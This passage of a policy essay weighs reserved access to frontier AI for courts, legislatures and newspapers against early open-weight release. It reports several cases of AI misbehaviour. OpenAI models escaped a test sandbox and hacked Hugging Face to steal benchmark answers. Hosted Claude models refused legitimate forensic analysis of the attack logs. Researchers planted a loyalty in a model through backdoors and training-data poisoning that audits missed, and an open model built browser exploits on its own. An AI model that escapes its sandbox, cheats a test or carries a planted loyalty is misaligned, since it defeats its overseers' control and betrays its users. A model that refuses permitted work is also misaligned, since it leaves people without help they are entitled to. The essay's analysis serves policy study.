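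There is no evidence that the government has done this, but the example shows how reserved access could cause the problem it is supposed to prevent. If the executive can secretly choose who gets the best AI, it can give its allies exclusive access while describing the arrangement as a security measure.

### What Congress and the courts received

Congress mostly received briefings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that in April the two companies gave classified briefings to a House committee's staff while they were working to get federal agencies access to their models. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of Mythos in May. A demonstration can help legislators understand a model, but it doesn't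 let them use the model to examine a ministry's records.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, arranged for all three branches to get Claude for $1 per agency for up to a year. The deal included updates to Anthropic's frontier models (GSA, 2025). It made Congress and the courts eligible for ordinary accounts on the same terms as the executive branch, but an executive agency had arranged it, and it did not guarantee access after the year ended. Neither Anthropic's accounts of Glasswing nor the executive order lists a court as a recipient of Mythos.

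Congress is partly responsible for its own lack of access to advanced AI. In September 2026, Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the Senate had not authorised the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI regulation (McDaniel, 2026, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*). The Senate also barred Claude from official use, according to The Next Web. Even if a developer had offered the Senate its best model that month, staff might have needed new rules before they could use it.

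In August, more than a month after the shutdown ended, several senators used their existing powers to question the executive. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Schiff's office published, they criticised the government's decisions about access. They said that even justified interventions could do harm if the standards were opaque, ad hoc or unpredictable, and noted that the department and Anthropic had negotiated for 18 days out of public view.

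### What a credible guarantee would need

A credible guarantee would have to keep access open even when the developer or the executive wants to end it. The institution would therefore need several suppliers, at least one of them beyond the reach of the same executive. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their newest models in June because of the same government, so an institution with accounts at both should also have an open model installed on its own hardware. The open model would be several months behind, but nobody could switch it off remotely. The institution would need to approve all of these systems in advance and practise moving its work between them.

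Reserved access would also need fast judicial review. A statute could require the government to give written reasons for cutting off a protected institution, and preserve its access until a judge rules, ideally within days. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to override restrictions. Anthropic has called for a transparent statutory process, but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

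Real emergencies, such as a stolen password that gives criminals access to a dangerous model, should be an exception. The developer could then suspend one account or one capability while leaving the rest of the institution's access in place. Without such limits, a government could call every interruption an emergency. If the government ignores the court altogether, only a model the institution controls itself is likely to keep running.

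Computing capacity may be a bigger problem than money. At Glasswing's prices, a committee could have Mythos Preview read a billion tokens and write 100 million for $37,500. But the White House opposed adding partners in April, partly out of concern that they would use computing power the government needed. In a crisis, the executive, the developer and thousands of companies might all want the same chips. The guarantee should therefore reserve enough capacity for a stated number of copies, and the institution should test from time to time that it can run them.

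Confidential use is harder to guarantee because developers monitor customers for good reasons. Anthropic's 30-day records help it find people trying to get around Fable's safeguards. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the institution's records and release them only if a judge found evidence of misuse. The developer could still run automatic filters, but its staff would not see a journalist's sources or a committee's questions. For the most sensitive work, the institution could run a model on its own hardware, even if that meant using an older one.

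Finally, access needs to be renewed regularly, since a model granted once falls behind open models within months. Anthropic's October programme promises approved security teams access to new models, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agreements to cover future models too. For checking institutions, the law could require developers to supply each new model when their own executives start using it, rather than when they release it. A developer planning a power grab might stop supplying models, but if the law also required it to report new internal models to several independent recipients, a missed delivery could be one of the first warnings.

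## Releasing near-frontier weights to everyone

Under any form of reserved access, someone other than the institution using the model controls it, and someone chooses who may use it. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody has either power over that model. But institutions still have to supply everything the model needs to run, and they have to trust weights that strangers trained.

### What publication adds

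When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to choose who receives them. Project Glasswing's launch partners included no court or newspaper, because Anthropic was looking for organisations that maintain critical software. A published model can be used by institutions that such a list leaves out, including courts and newspapers in countries that no American developer or official had in mind, and institutions that don't exist yet, such as an opposition party founded six months after the release. A president who wanted to know which institutions had the model couldn't demand a complete customer list, because none would exist.

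Nobody can recall the copies either. People who worry about misuse count this as a cost, but for a checking institution it is a major benefit. In June 2026, one government letter to Anthropic was enough to take Claude Fable 5 away from every customer. To do the same with a published model, a government would have to find every copy. Suppose 20 institutions each run one, and the government has a 90% chance of finding and disabling any given copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one keeps running is

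1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If all 20 rent chips from the same cloud company, the copies are not independent, and one order could stop them all.

Once a model's weights are public, a government can't delete them from computers it can't find, but it can ban people from using the model. A ban would probably stop courts and audit offices, which generally obey the law. In July 2026, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. The administration had rejected the idea by September.

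An institution also doesn't need anyone's permission to use a published model. It can remove safeguards that block its work, retrain the model on its own documents and keep its questions private. The provider of a hosted model can change how the model behaves without telling anyone. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but an auditor who investigated a developer through that developer's own service might never notice a similar change.

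Licences can still restrict what users may legally do. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). An institution that broke a licence might be sued, but the developer couldn't switch the model off.

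### Chips and staff

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 372 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3, compressed the same way, needs at least 18. A near-frontier release would probably be closer to Kimi K3's size, or larger. Earlier publication could therefore give many institutions a model too large to run themselves, when they could have run an older, smaller one.

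Institutions that run a downloaded model also need people to install it, secure it and check its answers. An audit office that wants an AI to read procurement records has to connect it to several databases, decide which staff may use it and make sure it can't alter the records. The provider of a hosted model does part of this work and watches for abuse, but an institution that downloads a model has to notice for itself if a clerk is using it to search for a neighbour's tax return.

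### Hidden flaws in published weights

An institution that downloads a model also has to worry about what its developer or someone else may have hidden in it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Ordinary performance tests usually reveal sabotage. Subversion ranges from a general political bias, which is fairly easy to detect, to a secret loyalty that leads the model to scheme for someone in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable of that kind of scheming but may be soon.

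Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger, are already feasible. An attacker can require two triggers at once, such as American computer code and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's tests are unlikely to activate the backdoor.

Even an honest developer can publish a compromised model, because outsiders can plant malicious text in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its open model R1 on that text, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

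The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted shows how narrow such a flaw can be, and audits by questioning mostly missed it. They trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would help one politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views of the right kind. They encouraged such acts in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

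Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of exposing the model's loyalty. None worked when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what would activate the loyalty. When the auditor did know which politician it was, the highest success rate was 17%.

Checking the training data worked better, but people who download an open model usually don't get the data. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also disclose the training data and code. It argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them. They are easier to evaluate than hosted models, and studying the weights may reveal things that questioning the model can't. But a parliament that downloads a model may still lack the training data, which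 is the evidence most likely to expose a planted loyalty.

Publishing the weights lets thousands of people look for flaws, but every institution that uses the model shares its flaws, and the developer can't withdraw it when someone finds one. A developer planning a power grab might even publish a compromised model in the hope that its opponents will adopt it.

Comparing several developers' models gives better protection if the developers are in rival countries, because rivals are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in their models. The developers could still have trained on the same poisoned web pages, so agreement between the models doesn't prove the models are safe.

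### The political case for open weights

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard made an early argument that closed models would concentrate power. He was responding to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to limit the public to a filtered service, while the companies keep the full model.

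Howard thought the full model would be far more powerful than the service and would help its owners build the next one faster. He expected people who wanted power to try to steal the weights, or to seek positions of authority at the companies and government departments that controlled them. Some groups, he thought, could end up more powerful than any state. He preferred to give everyone the full model because he thought most people would use it to create and protect.

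Howard's concern is close to Forethought's worry about exclusive access, but Forethought would often share capabilities with several trusted actors instead of everyone. Howard's remedy relies on defenders outnumbering attackers. Having more defenders helps if a thousand journalists can each investigate something different, but it helps much less if a leader can run a million copies of the model and each journalist can run only one.

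Howard called open source "not a silver bullet" and urged governments to take their time. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, an estimate that now looks much too low. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If transformative AI is close, governments have less time to wait and learn, but the power gap that worried Howard is also closer.

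Ben Brooks made a more practical case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks noticed that companies were starting to routinely publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI, for example, published its open model GPT-OSS two days before it released the stronger GPT-5. Brooks would have governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the models posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce.

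The most relevant part for checking institutions is Brooks's description of a closed provider's assurances of privacy and access as "parchment guarantees". A user who has the weights doesn't have to rely on those assurances. The shutdown of Fable 5 ten months later supports this point.

Brooks argued less convincingly that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was in August 2025, months before Mythos Preview. But Brooks accepted that dangerous open models might be impossible to withdraw, and was willing to require independent testing before release if necessary.

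Konwinski bases his case on democracy. He argues that a company that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor, and that its leaders' good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Democracy and open science both depend on broad participation, so a few companies shouldn't decide how the technology is governed. But he doesn't support openness at all costs. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, so any models it published would probably trail theirs.

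None of these writers proposes requiring companies to publish their best models. Their policies would protect developers who want to publish, which would keep alternatives available. A company planning a power grab could still keep its own model secret.

### The July 2026 letter

The technology industry made its own case on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The number of signatories grew quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 companies on the first day, Willison reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 as of 3 August.

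Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, but three days after the letter it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

Most of the letter is about markets. The signatories argue that open models let businesses and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider, and that competition spreads the gains from AI more widely.

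The signatories' security argument is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argue that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The signatories object to leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", which they present as a problem for competition and security. Someone worried about power grabs could reasonably build on that objection. But the letter doesn't mention coups or any other seizure of power, so it would be a mistake to count the 270 organisations as supporters of prepositioning.

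They also don't ask anyone to publish a frontier model. They suggest that organisations save frontier-scale AI for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised models for everything else, which supports waiting for later open models at least as well as it supports early release. The demand for models comparable to the attackers' is a better argument for early release. But someone staging an AI-enabled coup might have a leading developer's secret model, which ordinary criminals usually don't.

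Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Their arguments could still be right, but the letter contains little evidence for them beyond a comparison with open-source software.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The closest thing to a natural test came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the platform for open models, and gained access to some of its data and credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they got in on 11 July and that the company shut them out two days later.

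Hugging Face already used AI to sort its security alerts, and this helped it detect the intrusion. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the alerts didn't get a high enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running.

Staff then had to work out what the agents had done. They first used Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The attack logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one.

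The staff switched to a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days.

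This is a rare real measurement of setup time. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, five days after the agents got in. By then it had found that the hosted models wouldn't help, switched to an open one and analysed the logs. The open model, GLM-5.2, was only about a month old. Five days is probably close to the best any institution could manage, because Hugging Face's business is open models and it already had the chips and engineers.

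Smaller organisations might struggle to copy it. A reader commenting on the company's account asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for victims with few chips. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 at a reasonable cost. Neither offered a test, though the answer matters a lot to small organisations such as local newspapers.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. It then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had begun containing the damage and analysing the logs with open models.

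### Readiness or a stronger model?

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS, which trains security professionals, similarly advises having a tested model as the fallback rather than relying on an exception process. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

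This case is good evidence for readiness and for having a model that no one else controls, but much weaker evidence for releasing frontier weights early. Hugging Face could already use Fable, a stronger model than GLM-5.2, but Fable wouldn't do the investigation. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but it was good enough to investigate an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger prototype. If a trailing open model is adequate against attackers like these, there is less reason to accept the risks of releasing a frontier model to everyone.

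Reserved access might have worked too, if Hugging Face had arranged in advance for an account with fewer filters. The attack data would have had to leave the company's systems, but the refusals might not have happened. The company said its experience wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

However, GLM-5.2 was adequate for an investigation, which is easier than preventing an attack. The agents had already reached the production database and read the answers they wanted. Similar access might be enough for someone trying to steal a judge's private messages or a party's election plans. No one knows whether a frontier model would have helped Hugging Face stop the agents sooner, because the company didn't have one that would do the work.

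The agents also made the defenders' work easier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they attempted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Plotters' agents might instead delete the logs or fill them with convincing false evidence, which would make investigators more likely to need AI as good as the plotters'.

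### How closely this resembles a power grab

Some checking institutions could face almost the same task as Hugging Face did. Suppose an election commission discovers a week before a vote that an AI has broken into its voter register. The commission doesn't know who is responsible, has far more records than its staff can read, and can't safely send voters' details to an outside company. An open model it has already tested could help it find which entries the intruder changed.

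The Hugging Face case is a weaker parallel for an institution investigating someone else's systems. Hugging Face owned the machines and logs, so it could close the security hole, cancel the credentials and rebuild the damaged machines without anyone's permission. A legislature investigating a president's AI would first have to get the logs from the president's officials.

Hugging Face was also able to report the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI admitted responsibility and helped with the investigation. In a power grab, the police might answer to the people responsible, who would probably deny it.

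## What earlier release costs in misuse

Publishing a near-frontier model to help courts and newspapers also gives it to criminals, terrorists and would-be plotters. Open models with similar abilities would usually reach these people some months later anyway, so early release adds only the harm that the model lets them do in those months.

### Why only the extra months count

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that dangerous capabilities are hard to contain for long because they quickly become cheaper to reproduce. Building the first model with a given ability may take a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years an equivalent model can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Toner thinks a government could delay terrorists' access to such a model, but she thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would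 be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control has been feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas a published model is a file that anyone can copy.

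Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how to count the months of extra misuse that earlier release would allow. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and kept the weights private. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that this model also has strong abilities to build complete cyberattacks on its own. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the added harm from misuse would have been roughly the extra attacks between April and August.

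The added misuse could also last longer than that. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought China might soon tighten its rules on open models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, an American model released early might have no open equivalent for years, so both its benefits and its harms would continue. Other developers could also learn from a published frontier model, and would then release their own open models sooner.

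### A break-even calculation

Suppose early release lowers the probability of a successful power grab by q, and such a power grab would do harm H. Release comes n months sooner than it otherwise would. In each of those months, misuse does extra harm a, while defenders use the same model to prevent harm b. Early release is worthwhile if

q × H > n × (a − b).

The value of q is probably small, because a published model is better than other open models only for the n months they take to catch up. A single release can therefore affect only power grabs that happen in those months.

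Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. There is a 1% chance each year that someone attempts an AI-enabled power grab, so the chance over six months is 0.5%. Publishing a frontier model six months early cuts the plotters' chance of success by 10 percentage points. That makes q equal to 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%. If a successful power grab would do $100 trillion of harm, early release is worth $50 billion. Misuse adds $8 billion of harm a month and better defence prevents $3 billion, for a net cost of $30 billion over six months. Early release wins, but small changes can reverse the result:

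| Change to the example | Benefit | Net misuse cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $30 billion | Release early |
| Release cuts the plotters' chance of success by 5 points instead of 10 | $25 billion | $30 billion | Wait |
| Release adds a 0.2% chance of a $20 trillion pandemic | $50 billion | $70 billion | Wait |
| Release adds that pandemic risk, but attempts are five times as likely | $250 billion | $70 billion | Release early |

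In the original example, early release isn't worthwhile if it adds more than a 0.1% chance of the pandemic. Nobody can estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic or a coup that precisely. Money is also a crude measure of both harms, since an AI-backed dictatorship that lasted for centuries could do far more than $100 trillion of damage, and a pandemic far more than $20 trillion.

If a developer published every new model six months early, the public would always have AI six months more advanced than it otherwise would. The harms and benefits would both continue for as long as the policy did, so applying it to every model wouldn't by itself change how they compare. But the monthly harm would probably grow as models became more capable.

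### What an open model can do to Firefox

Z.ai's safeguards are unlikely to stop criminals from using GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers at CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

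Hackers had already taken an interest in the previous version, GLM-5.2. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant described discussions on Russian-language forums about how easy it was to get the model to help with hacking. This is evidence of interest, but not of how much damage the hackers did.

When the makers of a browser fix a security flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can use that code to work out what the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself for Firefox, which has about 200 million users. They set up the test to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version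 of Firefox came out.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

The $1,000 figure excludes startup costs. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

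Still, a criminal gang could afford $100,000, and once it had a working method, it could attack new versions cheaply. Ament and colleagues also warn that stronger open models might succeed against Chrome. They don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Why patching time matters

A model that finds flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them before attackers exploit them. Let the fix time be how long defenders need to find a flaw, correct it and install the correction, and the attack time be how long attackers need to build an attack once they have the model. Defenders are safe if

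fix time < head start + attack time.

When a developer publishes a model without giving defenders access first, defenders get no head start. Attackers may need only a day or two to exploit a flaw. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two flaws that attackers exploited about 10 and 20 hours after disclosure. TechInformed's *Building an automated pipeline with LLMs to discover novel unpatched software vulnerabilities* reports that mid-sized businesses take 56 days on average to remove security exposures, though it doesn't name the research behind the figure. If attackers need two days, a business that takes 56 days needs a head start of at least 54 days.

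Organisations have good reasons to be slow to install security fixes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), security teams often have to test that a fix won't crash their systems, and many fixes require shutting systems down. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed.

Even a quick software company leaves a gap between the day a fix becomes public and the day it ships. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, so a fix that becomes public the day after one update ships six days later. An attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an attack has four left to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster.

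Keeping source code private may not prevent AI-built attacks. Anthropic studied 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and found that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks. Epoch has not tested whether open models can do the same.

Defenders can achieve a lot if they get the model first, as Mozilla did through Project Glasswing. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to improvements in how the company used them. This is good evidence for giving defenders early access, but not for giving everyone access at once.

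Many checking institutions are probably slow to install security fixes. If a developer published a stronger model without warning, a provincial court that takes two months to install a fix would gain a tool for investigations but would be easier to hack for most of that time. Some of the harm from misuse could therefore fall on the institutions that early release is supposed to strengthen.

### Biological attacks

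Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the balance could be much worse in biology. In Anthropic's response to the July 2026 open-weights letter, he wrote that broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, showed that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

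Under the inequality for patching, if an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three years, defenders need a head start of two and a half years. Open models trail the frontier by months, so waiting for them doesn't give defenders enough time either. Early release adds to the shortfall, but most of it would exist anyway.

Amodei presented this as a worry to test before release, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The largest public laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual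 safety filters. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have helped people a lot or slightly hindered them.

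One explanation for the weak result was that a chatbot can't teach the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They reread participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that required choosing pieces of DNA and then assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical step could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

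Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore show a larger benefit, but nobody can tell from the old notebooks how much larger.

AI already helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, producing and spreading a weapon takes much more than answering difficult questions.

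These experiments used mainly closed models, so they are only indirect evidence about open ones. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. The best open models had probably surpassed those by December 2026, since open models trailed closed ones by no more than about ten months, even on private tests. The trial may therefore understate what a novice could do with today's open models.

An informal comparison also suggests that open models are good at ordinary biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports an expert's grades for answers to a harmless research question. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader can't establish which model is better, but the refusal shows why a legitimate researcher might prefer an open model.

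A serious attack is still hard to carry out, and none of these studies tested whether AI would help someone obtain dangerous materials, avoid detection and infect a large population. But Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that AI developers and the British and American testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. In the break-even calculation, even a tiny increase in the chance of a pandemic can outweigh all the other factors.

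### Publishing less dangerous weights

A developer could reduce the risk of misuse by publishing a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge. One method is data filtering, which means removing material on subjects such as dangerous viruses before training. This is safer than teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who removes the refusals can then use whatever the model knows.

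Someone could still train the published model on the missing material. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people remove safeguards from specialised biological models, including safeguards that rely on filtering training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, propose testing how well such safeguards hold up by measuring a model's remaining knowledge of viruses, including the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. A developer's model would need to pass tests like these both when training finished and after people had tried hard to restore the missing knowledge.

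A developer could also use modular training to try to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that it leaves out of the published version. Amodei calls research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. The policy writer Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks open models could become acceptable to security officials if dangerous abilities were separated so that nobody could easily train them back in. But Leicht treats this as a research goal, and it isn't clear that anyone can achieve it.

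If developers could leave dangerous biology knowledge out of a model, checking institutions would lose very little. A parliament needs a model that can work with law, accounts and government records, but it doesn't need expertise in virology. Cyber skills are harder to leave out, because much of what makes a model good at finding flaws in software also makes it good at writing software and fixing those flaws. A model without these skills would be safer to publish, but much less useful for inspecting a government's AI or securing an election commission's network.

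### Power grabs by smaller groups

Wide release might also let more people attempt a power grab, because AI could reduce the need for accomplices outside the government as well as inside it. If a published model can do the work of a large team of hackers and planners, a few people could disable communications during a constitutional crisis or tamper with a voter register just before an election. They might do this to help an ally in the army or government, even if they couldn't take over themselves.

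Suppose three people have exclusive access to the best AI. Each has a 2% chance of attempting a power grab and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try, so the total risk is about 3%. Publishing the model lets others resist, which lowers their chance of success to 30% and the total risk to about 1.8%. But it also gives the model to 500 small groups, each with a 1% chance of making an attempt. If each of the groups' attempts has a 0.2% chance of success, the groups add about 1 percentage point of risk and cancel most of the benefit. If the chance is 0.3%, they add about 1.5 points, and publishing the model increases the total risk.

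These numbers are also invented, and the small groups' chances would probably be lower, because these groups have far fewer chips than a government or leading AI company and no legal authority over soldiers, judges or officials. Many of their opponents would have the same published model and the computing power to run more copies of it. A faction that already controls some troops or a government department is more worrying, because a good model could supply the skills it lacks.

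Small groups that misuse AI could also make a power grab easier for someone else. Leicht argues that states won't tolerate technology that threatens their monopoly on violence, and expects the US government to respond to AI dangers with increasingly tight control. A series of cyberattacks could therefore give a president a popular reason to restrict everyone else's access to AI, including that of institutions that might later oppose the president.

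### Testing before release

Anthropic prefers to deal with misuse by requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei thinks such testing must be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has an interest in preventing them too. He also points out that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop terrorists.

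Testing is useful against disasters that come without warning because it can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But the results can be hard to interpret. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, one version outscored every virologist who had taken it. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model, but SecureBio was still uncertain whether a determined user could get around its safeguards.

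Testers of an open model should assume that people will remove its safeguards, so they would have to decide whether its underlying abilities were too dangerous to publish. But expert-level answers about viruses don't by themselves show how likely an attack is. A model could also become more dangerous after passing the tests. Toner warns that people might discover techniques that suddenly make existing models much better at hacking.

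Testing before release is much less useful against power grabs by a developer. Lawfare observes that rules about deployment miss some of the most serious risks, which might come from models that companies use internally. A chief executive could avoid a pre-release test by never releasing the best model. Mandatory testing could also be abused. Leicht expects US security agencies to start delaying some releases once they see new models first, even if they never formally prohibit any. A legislature waiting for a new model would need a deadline for the tests and a right to challenge a refusal.

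### Waiting for a first serious harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) favours letting open models spread until they cause a serious but limited disaster. Alexander argues that the public hates preparing for threats but reacts strongly after one appears. On this view, opposing open models now would use up political influence and probably fail, while governments would act anyway after the first major attack. Alexander would use that influence in advance only against dangers where waiting for an early sign would be too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

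Alexander thinks hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism is more frightening, but Alexander notes that most such attacks by non-state groups have killed nobody. Alexander expects AI to make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that would once have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and ban everything.

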